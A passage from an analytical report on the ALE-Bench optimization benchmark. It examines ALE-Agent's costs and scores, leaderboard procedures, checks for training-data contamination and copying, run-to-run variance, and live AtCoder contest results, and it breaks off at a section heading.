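Each version would need several runs because single results vary so much. Five runs each of ALE-Agent and the four alternatives would cost about $25,000 in model fees at 2025 prices. Ten problems might still be too few for a general conclusion. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), Gupta, Lei and colleagues tested 30 search designs with equal budgets on 12 combinations of model and problem and found none reliably better than the rest.

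In one informal comparison at similar cost, the agent in *KAPSO* averaged 1,909 on the lite problems for a total of $915, while ALE-Agent averaged 1,879 for $1,003. The agents are built differently, so their close scores suggest that budget may matter more than design, though a single pair of results could also agree by chance.

More search does not always bring large gains. In *EvoX* (2026), Liu, Agarwal and colleagues started three later search systems from ALE-Agent's finished programs, and the best raised the average only from 1,875 to 1,958. *Organon* (2026) reports an average of 2,479 from the same starting point.

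Choosing among 1,000 programs also raises the risk of picking one that does well only on the 50 public cases. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin tested for this in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025). On the lite problems, they ran the five programs with the best public scores on the hidden cases and took the highest result. This raised the average only from 1,923.5 to 1,927, so the program with the best public score was usually about as good as any of the other four. They tested their own system, not ALE-Agent, but both systems chose programs by their public scores.

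### A thousand programs against a dozen

ALE-Agent also tries far more programs than the people it ranks against. Sakana AI's upper estimate is that a person makes a dozen revisions in a four-hour contest, or about one every 20 minutes. ALE-Agent produced a new program about every 14 seconds. If each program ran for two seconds on each of the 50 cases, the tests alone took about 28 hours of processor time per problem. Imajuku and colleagues consider 1,000 programs unrealistic for a human even in a two-week contest.

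The agent and a human contestant are much closer in the number of successive steps they take. With seven to ten expansions, the agent's final program can have at most about ten ancestors, each the product of up to three turns. A person who makes a dozen revisions builds a chain of about the same length. At each step the agent chooses from up to 90 programs it has written and tested, while the person writes one. People reject many ideas before writing any code because they can see that an idea is too slow or doesn't fit the problem. ALE-Agent does some of this when it plans an improvement, but it relies much more on testing.

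ALE-Agent's rank in the top 6.8% means that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about $100, a fast way to test programs and four hours per problem, reached the same average performance as a person at that rank, although half of the problems came from contests that gave people one to two weeks. The rank therefore doesn't mean that the agent understands these problems as well as that person does. A company with a routing problem may care only about the performance, since $100 is little to pay for a good program, but the number of attempts matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know how well a model reasons.

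### The weaknesses Sakana AI found

Sakana AI reported several failures by ALE-Agent. The agent sometimes could not fix a bug, and it repeatedly wrote programs that exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how their running time would grow with input size. It also kept working on parts of a program that had little effect on the score.

The last of these may arise because the agent picks its hints at random, without checking what limits a program's performance. If a delivery program already has good neighbour moves but spends most of its two seconds recalculating the length of the whole route, it needs the hint about speed. If all four hints are equally likely, about three-quarters of the 30 requests will give the model a different hint. The agent can tolerate this waste because seven or eight requests will still include the hint about speed.

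Sakana AI also reports that the agent struggled in two-week contests and on problems that called for something other than simulated annealing. It had particular trouble when finding a good algorithm required watching how a program behaves, guessing why it falls short and designing the next version based on that guess. ALE-Agent's requests contain scores and error messages, but no pictures of the solutions or measurements of which part of a program takes the most time. A low score can show that a delivery route is long, for example, but not that the courier crosses the city twice for a single customer.

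Sakana AI proposes giving the agent more of the tools that human experts use and more detailed feedback on how its programs run. This might help most on problems like AHC008, where the agent scored only seven points more with about 1,000 programs than plain refinement did.

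## The public leaderboard and later uses of the benchmark

ALE-Agent's result of 1,879 and most of the other results described so far come from models of spring 2025. Sakana AI has since tested newer models and publishes the results on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's first version dates from 17 June 2025 and a large update from 21 March 2026, and entries for later models have been added since. Other groups republish these results or use the same problems to test their own systems. On AHC039, the only problem that allows a direct comparison, one new model scored 5% higher than the program that *ShinkaEvolve* produced in 2025, and another scored 2% lower. Sakana AI also changed the test procedure, so most old and new averages can't be compared directly.

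### How the leaderboard tests a model

In the 2025 paper, models had four hours to refine their programs, but the leaderboard limits the number of rounds instead. The conference poster by Imajuku and colleagues lists five budgets, called self-refine x1, x2, x4, x8 and x16. At x1 the model writes a program and can't revise it, while at x16 it can rewrite the program repeatedly in response to the test results.

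At x1, Sakana AI uses the median of 15 responses, so that a typical response represents the model rather than a lucky or unlucky one. This makes the averages considerably steadier. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's performance on one problem varies between responses with a standard deviation of 200 points. Chance alone would then move the average over 40 problems by about 32 points with a single response per problem, but by only about 10 with the median of 15. Picking the best of the 15 would raise the average by around 350 points without any improvement in the model.

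| Setting | When the model stops | Program that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, 2025 paper | At its first valid program, or after five tries | The last one it wrote |
| Refinement, 2025 paper | After four hours | The best on the 50 public cases |
| Leaderboard, x1 | After one response, sampled 15 times | The median of the 15 on 50 local cases |
| Leaderboard, x16 | After 16 rounds | The outcome of those rounds |

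The one-shot test and the x1 setting are similar but treat failed programs differently. If a model's programs fail 40% of the time and each try is independent, the five tries in the one-shot test leave it without a valid program on about 1% of problems. At x1, if failed programs count as the lowest scores, the median program is a failure whenever at least eight of the 15 fail, which happens on about 21% of problems. A model that fails only 10% of the time almost always ends up with a valid program under either procedure. Old one-shot scores and new x1 scores are therefore roughly comparable for reliable models, but much less so for unreliable ones.

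The refinement results are harder to compare. In four hours, o4-mini-high wrote roughly 150 programs per problem and DeepSeek-R1 about 50, because o4-mini-high answered faster. At x16, both would get the same small number of attempts. If a new model at x16 averages more than o4-mini-high's 1,520, that is good evidence of progress, because it had only about a tenth of the attempts. A lower average would show little, since the new model might have overtaken o4-mini-high with more rounds.

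A third source of confusion is the choice of problems. In 2025, the technology news site The Decoder reported a score of 1,411 for o4-mini-high, 109 points below the average in the previous paragraph. Both figures are correct, but the lower one covers only the ten lite problems. The choice of problems can also change the gap between two models' scores. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4.1 mini by three points on the full version and by 134 on the lite version.

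The safest comparison is therefore between two models with the same budget in the same edition of the leaderboard. ALE-Agent's result of 1,879 comes from the lite version, with a four-hour limit and about 1,000 programs per problem. A leaderboard average over 40 problems shares none of these conditions.

### Newer models on AHC039

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) quotes three later leaderboard entries for AHC039, the problem on which ALE-Agent would have finished fifth. In each test case, the program receives a map of mackerels and sardines and draws one closed outline with only horizontal and vertical sides and a limited total length. The score for each map is the number of mackerels inside the outline minus the number of sardines inside, plus one, with a minimum of zero. The program has two seconds per map, and its total score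 is the sum over 150 hidden maps.

The entries are for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model at its "Max" setting, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| Entry | Total score | Compared with the human winner | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Max, x16 | 589,508 | +4.0% | $59.60 |
| Human winner | 566,997 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5, x16 | 549,790 | −3.0% | $47.50 |
| Claude Opus 5, x1 | 543,052 | −4.2% | $1.80 |

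GPT-6 Astra would have won the contest by a wide margin, with outlines that enclosed a surplus of about 3,930 mackerels per map, around 150 more than the human winner's. It used only the leaderboard's plain refinement procedure, without ALE-Agent's tree search. In 2025, no model reached a performance of 2,000 on any problem in the one-shot test, and the best refinement result on any problem was 2,545.

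These entries don't include either model's average over all 40 problems or its percentile. AHC039 is also a favourable problem, because it comes from a short contest and simulated annealing works well on it. The human winner published an explanation of his solution in 2024, which newer models may have seen in training.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) developed TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training a model by reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem. Liang and colleagues list its score on AHC039 as 567,062, which is 65 points above the human winner's, or less than half a fish per map. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the winner is about 350 times as large. Because of the limit at first place, ALE-Bench would give both programs the human winner's performance value, so only the raw scores show the difference.

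### What sixteen rounds add

For Claude Opus 5, moving from x1 to x16 raised the total by 6,738 points, or 1.2%, and multiplied the cost by 26. If the $1.80 is the price of one response, sixteen would cost $28.80. Much of the remaining cost may come from refinement requests, which also contain earlier code and test results.

A gain of 1.2% can matter among the leaders. Liang and colleagues rescored the AHC039 program from *ShinkaEvolve*, which would have taken second place, and found it 1.0% behind the human winner. Opus 5 gained more than that from refinement, but not enough to reach first place.

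The small gain also reflects how much better models' first programs have become. In 2025, a model's first valid program was usually crude, and four hours of refinement raised the four models' averages by 448 to 679 performance points. On AHC039, a typical first program by Opus 5 already scored within about 4% of the winning human's total. Such a program probably contains most of the ideas that models in 2025 reached only after many rounds, so there is less left to improve. Extra rounds might help more on a long-contest problem, where a good method is harder to find at the start.

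Each program also costs much more than before. At x16, Opus 5 cost roughly $3 per round, compared with about 11 cents per response for ALE-Agent in 2025. Part of the difference is the price of the model, and part is probably that newer models reason more before they answer. Counting programs therefore understates how much computing a model used. Opus 5 at x16 cost about half as much per problem as ALE-Agent, but produced a fiftieth as many programs.

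It is hard to tell how much of the 1.2% gain came from refinement and how much from chance. Liang and colleagues ran Opus 5 on AHC039 ten times in their own loop, without special guidance. The average score was 550,220, almost the same as the leaderboard's x16 entry, but the best was 574,737. If the scores are normally distributed, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 16,000 points, more than twice the gain from x1 to x16. The leaderboard's procedure may vary less than theirs, but one pair of entries on one problem is still weak evidence about the value of more rounds. An average over all 40 problems would be much better evidence.

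### Copies of the leaderboard at Epoch AI and Stanford

Epoch AI republishes the leaderboard's results in its collection of AI benchmarks. Its chart shows average performance by default and can also show contest rank. The numbers come from Sakana AI, so the chart does not independently confirm them. Epoch AI describes the models as refining their programs over a fixed time budget. That matches the 2025 experiments, but the leaderboard uses fixed numbers of rounds, so a slow model does not lose attempts because of its speed.

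A database at Stanford University's AIMS Lab includes a more drastically simplified version of ALE-Bench. It covers 102 models, 40 problems and all five budgets, but records only whether the judge accepted each program. A program only has to produce valid output to be accepted. Of the food delivery programs described earlier, the one that serves the first 50 orders one at a time scores about 1,818 points per map and the well-refined one scores about 16,667, but both count as 1 because the judge accepts them.

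The listed values are all multiples of 0.005, or 1/200, which fits 40 problems at five budgets each. A value of 0.980 thus means 196 of a model's 200 programs were valid.

| Model | Share accepted | Programs out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex (high) | 1.000 | 200 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.980 | 196 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh) | 0.980 | 196 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 0.975 | 195 |
| Claude Fable 5 (high) | 0.960 | 192 |
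| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 0.950 | 190 |
| o3-high | 0.945 | 189 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.920 | 184 |

By these values, o4-mini-high, a small model from spring 2025, ties GPT-5.3 Codex and beats Claude Fable 5. It also beats o3-high, although o3-high averaged about 200 performance points more in the 2025 one-shot test. The top 36 models differ by at most 17 programs out of 200, and two have perfect scores. Imajuku and colleagues chose problems without a right answer to avoid this saturation.

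The x1 setting also makes the acceptance rate less useful as a measure of reliability. A program that exceeds the time limit scores nothing, but Sakana AI takes the median of 15 responses, which usually excludes the failed ones. A model that writes a faulty program one time in five would therefore still appear almost perfect.

A database that needs binary results could use performance thresholds instead of validity, for example by recording separately whether a program reached 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400. The average human reaches 1,600 in 23.8% of contests, so that threshold would separate strong models from weak ones far better than validity does.

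### Improving ALE-Agent's finished programs

Several research groups have used ALE-Bench to test search systems instead of models. Some started from programs that ALE-Agent had already written, which partly explains why their averages look impressive. Because ALE-Agent had already spent about $100 on each problem, these experiments measure how much the search systems improved on its programs.

*ShinkaEvolve* describes the best documented later use of the benchmark. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin took ALE-Agent's best program for each of the ten lite problems and had their system revise it over 50 generations, guided by the score on the public cases. They then ran the best revised program for each problem on the hidden cases. The average performance rose by about 2.3%, from 1,879 to 1,923.5.

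More than half of that gain came from AHC039, where the program's performance rose from 2,880 to 3,140, moving it from fifth place to second. This added 26 points to the ten-problem average, which rose by about 44 in total. Performance on the other nine problems rose by an average of about 20 points.

*ShinkaEvolve* improved ALE-Agent's AHC039 program but kept its basic method. The program used simulated annealing to adjust the outline and a kd-tree, a data structure that divides the map into ever smaller regions, to find nearby fish quickly. *ShinkaEvolve* stored each region's boundaries and fish count so that the program does not have to count the same fish again, which lets annealing try more moves in two seconds. It also made a larger share of those moves useful by adding a neighbour move that picks a fish on the wrong side of the outline, such as a mackerel outside it, and moves the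 nearest edge to correct the mistake.

The change was more substantial on AHC025, where contestants use a balance scale to compare two groups of items at a time and, after a fixed number of weighings, must divide all the items into groups of nearly equal weight. *ShinkaEvolve* improved the way the program estimates unknown weights and eventually replaced simulated annealing with greedy moves and a more targeted local search. In general, though, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin found that the new programs stayed close to ALE-Agent's and, on many of the problems, still had ample room for improvement compared with the best human solutions. They warn that the system may have become tied to the programs it started from.

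*EvoX* reports the larger gain, to an average of 1,958, with a system that revises its own search strategy as well as the programs. From the same starting point, the researchers' own run of *ShinkaEvolve* averaged 1,914.6, and OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, averaged 1,902.9. On AHC016, a program has to recognize graphs after random noise has altered them. The earlier program compared graphs by counting the edits needed to turn one into another, which takes a lot of computation. *EvoX* found a program that instead compares short summaries of each graph's block structure, chosen to change little under noise. On AHC024, which involves compressing a map, *EvoX* made annealing concentrate on the boundaries between areas. It gained less on AHC025, where the researchers suspect that a strong initial program kept the search near a local optimum.

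The *EvoX* results are also a partial check on earlier figures. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues list ALE-Agent at 1,874.8, compared with 1,879.3 in the original paper, and their average for *ShinkaEvolve* is about nine points below the published one. These small differences suggest that the averages are reasonably reproducible. They also mean that the 12-point gap between *ShinkaEvolve* and OpenEvolve is too small to show which is better. The 83-point gain by *EvoX* over ALE-Agent is more convincing, although it comes from only ten problems.

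### Systems with other starting points

The agent in *KAPSO* slightly outscored ALE-Agent at a similar cost, and its average put it in the top 6.1%. It had to write a C++ program for each lite problem, apparently without one of ALE-Agent's programs to build on.

The *KAPSO* agent's lead depends heavily on AHC016, a long-contest problem on which it scored 2,022 and ALE-Agent scored 1,457. On the other nine problems, ALE-Agent averaged about 1,926 and the *KAPSO* agent about 1,897. The *KAPSO* agent did better on most problems, but ALE-Agent's 2,880 on AHC039 outweighed many of those smaller wins. With so few problems, one exceptional result can decide which agent appears to be ahead, and *KAPSO* warns about this noise.

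*KAPSO* also compares ALE-Agent with a one-shot result of 832 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That number matches the model's average on all 40 problems, while the agents' results cover only the lite version. The lite problems are harder on the whole, so the comparison probably understates the agents' advantage over a single response.

Liang and colleagues used AHC039 to study whether a short statement of values in an agent's instructions changes the programs it writes. The agent was Claude Opus 5, working through Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming tasks. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, or at most seven and a half hours, nearly twice the length of a typical short contest. Only the code and notes the agent had saved carried over between sessions. The researchers supplied a starting program, which was probably not one of ALE-Agent's finished programs because they scanned the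 starting files for the names of winning methods and for tuned parameter values.

They tested four value statements, a placebo of similar length about things like rain and birdsong, and a version that told the agent it had no values. Two of the value statements made a clear difference.

| Instructions | Average of ten runs | Difference from "no values" |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | +3.9% |
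| Placebo | 549,616 | −0.1% |
| Conservation | 511,544 | −7.0% |

The openness statement was an instruction to the agent to pursue several approaches at once and to prefer a bold rewrite to a small adjustment. The conservation statement was an instruction to take the smallest well-tested step and, once a problem was solved, to "bank it and stop". All ten openness runs scored higher than all ten conservation runs. Because the placebo had almost no effect, the length of the text cannot explain the difference.

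On an optimization problem, these statements are close to instructions about how to search. It is not surprising that an agent scores poorly when it is told to stop once it has a working solution. In 2025, OpenHands received somewhat similar advice, stopped early, and also did badly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a few sentences of search advice can affect an agent's score than that an AI system has values in a human sense.

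The openness statement mainly improved the weaker runs. The best openness run scored 578,866, less than 1% above the best run without values, but the average openness run came much closer to its best score than the average run without values did. The agent could thus match or beat the human winner fairly regularly on this problem, for an average of about $31 in API fees. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the same advice would help on the other 39 problems.

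Their six tasks also included puzzles and data matching. Across all of them, scores were more closely related to the size and complexity of the final programs than to the number of test runs, the cost or the running time. This fits the leaderboard, where a much larger budget brought only a small gain. It doesn't show that writing a longer program raises the score, since a better algorithm may need more code.

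Researchers can also use the benchmark to improve the agent itself, rather than the programs it writes. *Evolving Excellence* (2025) describes Artemis, a system that rewrites an ALE agent's prompts and search strategy. The prompts begin with a simple request to reason step by step and evolve to include checklists for self-correction. Artemis also tries search methods such as beam search and taboo memory, a record of earlier attempts that helps the agent avoid repeating them. Because the benchmark has a fixed set of 40 problems, researchers might tune an agent on the same problems they use to score it, and the score may then overstate how well the agent would do in a new contest. They can avoid this by tuning on older contests and testing on later ones.

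### Who ran the tests

Sakana AI, which co-created the benchmark, produced the leaderboard entries and the *ShinkaEvolve* results. Imajuku helped with the ALE-Bench part of *ShinkaEvolve*, so the team knew the software well, but it was testing its own company's system. The *EvoX* and *KAPSO* teams also tested their own systems, as did Liang and colleagues.

The results also come from different machines. Gideoni and colleagues ran the lite problems on their own computers and adjusted the time limits until the initial programs worked. They used identical machines for every method, so their comparison between methods is fair, but they caution against comparing their scores with anyone else's. The same problem affects close results on AHC039, where the scores come from several teams. A slightly faster processor could easily explain TTT-Discover's 65-point lead over the human winner, but it is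 very unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's lead of 22,511 points.

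## Checks for contamination, copying and chance

An AI system can do well on an old contest for reasons other than skill. The model may have read about the problem during training, its program may copy a human's, the benchmark may have computed the wrong rank, or the run may have been lucky. Imajuku and colleagues checked for the first three in 2025 and offered an argument about luck. Their checks cover the models and agents of that year, not the newer models on the leaderboard.

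### Performance before and after the cutoff

AtCoder publishes its problems and many contestants publish their solutions, so both can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. If contamination raises performance, a model should do better on contests from before its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end) than on later ones.

Imajuku and colleagues plotted each model's performance against contest date and marked the model's cutoff with a vertical line. For DeepSeek-R1 they used the release date because they found no official cutoff. They saw no notable change at the line for any model and concluded that contamination had little effect. Their conference poster also reports no significant trend but gives no statistical test.

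Such a chart can show only a large effect, because few contests fall after the cutoff. Gideoni and colleagues give January 2025 as the cutoff for the Gemini 2.5 models. The newest problem in ALE-Bench dates from April 2025, and only five of the 40 problems are from 2025.

The published results of the refinement test allow a rough version of the comparison for three of the models. The table includes only short contests because the models do better on them and four of the five 2025 contests were short.

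| Model | Average on 19 short contests before 2025 | Average on 4 short contests in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 1,651 | 1,799 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,274 | 1,387 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,319 | 1,028 |

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and it did about 290 points worse on that year's contests than on earlier ones. Contamination could produce this gap, but chance easily could too. The model's results on short contests have a standard deviation of about 500 points, so the difference between an average of four contests and an average of 19 has a standard error of about 275. With this much variation, the chart would probably still look flat even if contamination added 300 points to every older result.

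The method works better with a long series of problems. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* uses this kind of comparison over time. Websites such as Codeforces and Project Euler suit it well because they have released problems steadily, Codeforces since 2010 and Project Euler since 2001. People had already noticed informally that GPT-4 did far worse on recent Codeforces problems than on older ones. AtCoder holds too few heuristic contests to provide a comparable number of problems.

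Contamination may also not cause a sudden drop in scores at the cutoff. Explanations of a contest accumulate over months and years, so the training data may contain much less about a problem from just before the cutoff than about one from 2021. Using a model's release date as the dividing line is even less precise, because its training data end some time earlier.

For ALE-Agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the comparison depends on one contest, AHC046. The other nine lite problems, including AHC039, where the agent got its best result, date from before 2025. On AHC046 it scored 2,153, slightly below its average of 2,285 for short contests. This does not suggest that the agent relied on remembered solutions, but it is only one result.

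The comparison cannot be made for any model with a cutoff after April 2025, because all 40 problems predate the cutoff. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026, very probably have cutoffs after that date. The promised new problems would make the comparison possible again, but in July 2026 the database at Stanford's AIMS Lab still listed 40 problems.

The benchmark's popularity adds to the risk. AHC039 has become a common test problem, as Liang and colleagues note, and several papers describe what good programs for it do. ALE-Agent's program is on AtCoder's website. A model trained in 2026 may therefore have learned from other AI systems' solutions as well as human ones. A live contest avoids this because nobody has published a solution when it starts.

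### Twelve programs and one reader

To check for copying, an AHC organizer who co-wrote the paper and knows the leading human solutions read all 12 programs that reached a performance of 2,000 in the refinement test. Six were by o4-mini-high, three by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4.1 mini. The organizer found none that resembled a human submission closely enough in style or logic to suggest plagiarism.

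This makes it unlikely that any of the 12 is a straightforward copy of a leading solution. The organizer might still miss a copy of a good but obscure solution, since nobody can remember every entrant's program. AtCoder could search for such copies with software that compares each AI program with every human submission.

The review also left out ALE-Agent, whose programs reached 2,000 on three of the lite problems. Imajuku and colleagues analyzed its AHC039 program but don't report comparing it with human submissions.

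Borrowed ideas are much harder to detect than borrowed code. For example, three of the 12 programs were written for the food delivery problem, AHC006, and had closely matched results. The similarity could come from the problem itself or from published explanations in all three models' training data. A program that a model writes from such an explanation, without copying code, has its own structure and variable names and would pass the organizer's review.

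A model that had read an explanation of AHC006 would have an advantage over the people on that contest's leaderboard, even if it copied nothing. Human contestants also learn from explanations of old problems, which nobody considers cheating, but these contestants had no explanation of AHC006 while they were competing. Researchers could test for this advantage by changing a problem's rules so that the published method no longer fits. No human leaderboard exists for the changed problem, so they could compare only raw scores.

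### A fifth place that AtCoder confirmed

Even without contamination or copying, a program could get the wrong rank if ALE-Bench's copy of the judging system differed from the original. Imajuku and colleagues checked this by resubmitting ALE-Agent's AHC039 program to AtCoder, and the official score confirmed its fifth place.

This one submission tested the sandbox's speed, the scorer, the hidden cases and the ranking together. For example, a sandbox much faster than AtCoder's machines would have produced too high a score.

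AHC039 is a simple case, however, because its total is a plain sum, the lite version uses all its hidden cases, and the contest took place after AtCoder moved to the hardware that ALE-Bench copies. The resubmission could not have revealed a mistake in how scores are rescaled for AHC016 or AHC025, or in the leaderboards that the framework rebuilds for long contests in the lite version.

*Organon* provides a different, broader check. It gives scores for ALE-Agent's finished programs, each averaged over three evaluations. On seven of the ten lite problems, including AHC016 and AHC025, these scores differ from the original results by 16 points on average and 41 at most.

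| Problem | Imajuku and colleagues | *Organon* |
|---|---|---|
| AHC008 | 1,189 | 1,186 |
| AHC011 | 1,652 | 1,652 |
| AHC015 | 2,446 | 2,405 |
| AHC016 | 1,457 | 1,451 |
| AHC024 | 1,980 | 1,977 |
| AHC025 | 1,331 | 1,371 |
| AHC026 | 1,965 | 1,981 |

The benchmark therefore gives nearly the same result when someone scores the same program again. An error in its software, though, would probably affect both sets of results. *Organon* also implies an average of about 1,875 for ALE-Agent, almost exactly the figure in *EvoX*, so the two papers may not have measured it independently.

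### One run of each system

Running an agent again differs from rescoring its program, because the second run may produce a completely different program. Imajuku and colleagues ran each configuration once. They argue that "the variance in the outcome is low" because the luck of individual steps evens out over a contest's long process of trial and error. In an appendix, however, they call further experiments with multiple runs essential.

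The argument is partly right, because a system that writes 100 programs and submits the best depends less on any single lucky or unlucky response. If the programs were independent and their scores followed a bell curve, the best score of 100 would vary less than half as much between runs as the score of a single program.

But the programs in a refinement run aren't independent, because each one builds on earlier ones. Suppose one run on the food delivery problem starts with a way of storing the route that makes replacing an order fast, and another starts with a slower one. The next 100 programs may all inherit that choice, so luck at an early step affects the rest of the run instead of averaging out.

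The earlier comparison of the plain refinement loop with ALE-Agent's similar base version suggests that chance variation is considerable, with a standard deviation of roughly 234 points per problem. At that level, the standard error would be about 74 points for an average over ten problems and about 37 for an average over 40.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents optimize whole applications, measured run-to-run variation by running eight agents three times on every task. An agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. The top two agents and the last one kept their places in all three rounds, but Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash swapped third and fourth place. A single run would have been enough to identify the best agent, but not to rank two agents with similar scores.

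If one result is 1,000 points higher, the average rises by 100 points on the lite version and 25 on the full version. Near the middle of the human distribution, 100 points correspond to about ten percentage points, roughly the gap between ALE-Agent's first two versions.

*The FM Agent* (2025) claims a new record on the lite version with an average of 1,976, which is 97 points above ALE-Agent's. A gain of 970 points on a single problem would produce the same lead. If both agents' scores vary by 234 points per problem, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 105, so the lead could be luck. It comes entirely from long contests, where the FM agent averaged 1,702 against ALE-Agent's 1,474. On short contests, the FM agent's average works out at about 2,251, slightly below ALE-Agent's 2,285. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 616 points that tree search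 and the extra programs added to ALE-Agent's average, which is almost six times the standard error.

The same estimate gives a rough margin of error for "top 6.8% of humans". Two standard errors either side of ALE-Agent's 1,879 is a range of about 1,730 to 2,030, or roughly the top 11% to the top 4%. The true range may be narrower, because the estimate comes from systems that followed a single path, while ALE-Agent makes 30 parallel requests and so probably depends less on one early choice.

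Running too few evaluations can also mislead researchers about which method is better. In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues compared scaffolds that search methods had designed for competition mathematics. A scaffold found by random sampling seemed to do better than the one found by *ShinkaEvolve* when each was evaluated three times, but the difference disappeared with ten evaluations.

Repeated runs on the same problems would not remove the uncertainty about how an agent would do on others. ALE-Agent's ten results range from 1,189 to 2,880, with a standard deviation of about 520. If the ten problems were a random sample of all possible AHC problems, the agent's average would estimate its general level with a standard error of about 165 points. This uncertainty matters a great deal when predicting an agent's result in the next contest, though less when comparing two agents on the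 same ten problems.

Imajuku and colleagues also point out that AtCoder's organizers and contestants trust ratings based on a limited number of contests. That is a reasonable defence of using 40 problems, but a weaker one of using ten. AI systems are also less consistent than people, as o4-mini-high's results showed, so it takes more results to establish their average performance.

### Why a lite average is not a full average

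To check whether ten problems can stand in for 40, Imajuku and colleagues compared the lite and full versions on 73 sets of results. These came from 22 models, each tested in three programming languages, plus four refinement runs and three OpenHands runs. As with o4-mini-high, they recalculated the lite results from the full tests instead of running the systems again.

The lite and full averages had a high correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line. But the ten lite problems are also part of the full 40, and this overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 even if performance on the ten were unrelated to performance on the other 30. The 73 results also include many weak models, which are easy to tell apart from strong ones on any set of problems.

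Another measure, Kendall's τ, compares the order of every pair of results. It was 0.70, which means that about 15% of pairs change order between the two versions. The lite version can therefore distinguish weak systems from strong ones, but it is less reliable for systems that are close together.

The slope of the line is about 0.7, so a system that averages 100 points more on the full version tends to average only about 70 more on the lite version. Weak systems get similar averages on both, while stronger ones drop further on the lite version. The percentiles in the following table use average performance, and each row describes the same set of programs.

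| System | Full average | Full percentile | Lite average | Lite percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-4.1 mini | 625 | Top 96.8% | 618 | Top 96.9% |
| OpenHands, o4-mini-high | 918 | Top 81.6% | 859 | Top 86.7% |
| Refinement, GPT-4.1 mini | 1,217 | Top 51.5% | 1,016 | Top 73.4% |
| Refinement, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,352 | Top 36.8% | 1,198 | Top 54.1% |
| Refinement, o4-mini-high | 1,520 | Top 22.3% | 1,411 | Top 31.2% |

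Imajuku and colleagues advise against comparing averages from different versions. With the averages in the table, such a comparison would put GPT-4.1 mini (1,217 on the full version) ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,198 on the lite version), although Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on both versions.

ALE-Bench attributes the lower averages on the lite version to the choice of harder problems. Performance depends on rank, so a problem that is equally hard for everyone doesn't lower anyone's performance. The lite problems must therefore be harder for these AI systems relative to people.

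This affects any human percentile based on a lite average. The human averages cover all the contests each person entered, so they are closer to the full version. A lite percentile therefore compares an AI system's results on ten problems that are unusually hard for AI with people's results on a much broader selection. The poster places Gemini 2.5 Pro with plain refinement in the top 54.1%, which suggests it is slightly worse than the typical regular contestant. The same run is in the top 36.8% on all 40 problems.

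ALE-Agent's "top 6.8%" may understate its ability for the same reason. But none of the 73 results came from a tree search, and none had a full average above 1,520, so the pattern may not hold for an agent this strong. Running ALE-Agent on the other 30 problems would have settled this for about $3,000 in model fees.

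## Live contests as a test of the benchmark

A live contest avoids the contamination risk of ALE-Bench's old problems. The AI system also competes against people working at the same time, and AtCoder runs the final tests on its own machines.

Five live results stand out. ALE-Agent competed under the account name fishylene, with AtCoder's permission.

| Contest | Length | System | Models | Result |
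|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC046, April 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent, in development | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 154th |
| AHC047, May 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21st of more than 1,000 |
| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI system | Not named | 2nd |
| AHC058, December 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent, newer version | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1st, against 804 people |
| World Tour Finals, 2026 | 2 days | OpenAI system | Not named | 1st |

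The results improve over time, but the systems changed as well, so the table does not trace the progress of a single agent.

### AHC046, live and on the benchmark

An early version of ALE-Agent entered AHC046 live, and the problem later became part of ALE-Bench. The live contest and the benchmark can therefore be compared on the same problem, although Imajuku and colleagues used a different configuration in each.

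| | Live contest | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,915 | 2,153 |
| Expert hints | No | Yes |
| Search | Two trees, 50 new programs per expansion | One tree, 30 new programs per expansion |
| Submissions | After any five-minute check that found an improvement | One, at the end |

The results are similar enough to suggest that the benchmark is a fair imitation of the contest. They are not a replication, because a difference in the agent could hide a difference between the settings. For example, the hints may have raised the benchmark result, and the chance to submit several programs may have raised the live result. The designers had also seen an agent attempt AHC046 live, which may have influenced the finished version.

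Chance alone could explain the gap of 238 points. If the standard deviation of single runs is about 234 points, as the earlier estimate suggests, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 330. To test the benchmark properly, the researchers would have to run the live configuration on it several times.

The live run is more informative about the agent's design. On the benchmark, the two versions of ALE-Agent without tree search scored only 725 and 737 on AHC046. The live agent, which used tree search but no hints, scored almost 1,200 points more, so the hints were not essential, at least on this problem. As on the benchmark, though, the result does not show how much of the gain came from the tree and how much from the extra programs.

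Sakana AI describes 154th place as the top 16%. That is a rank in one contest, whereas ALE-Agent's "top 6.8%" on the benchmark compares averages over many contests, so the live result is not as much worse as it sounds. Someone who averaged a performance of 1,915 would be in about the top 6% of regular contestants, because few people can perform at that level every time.

### From 21st place to first

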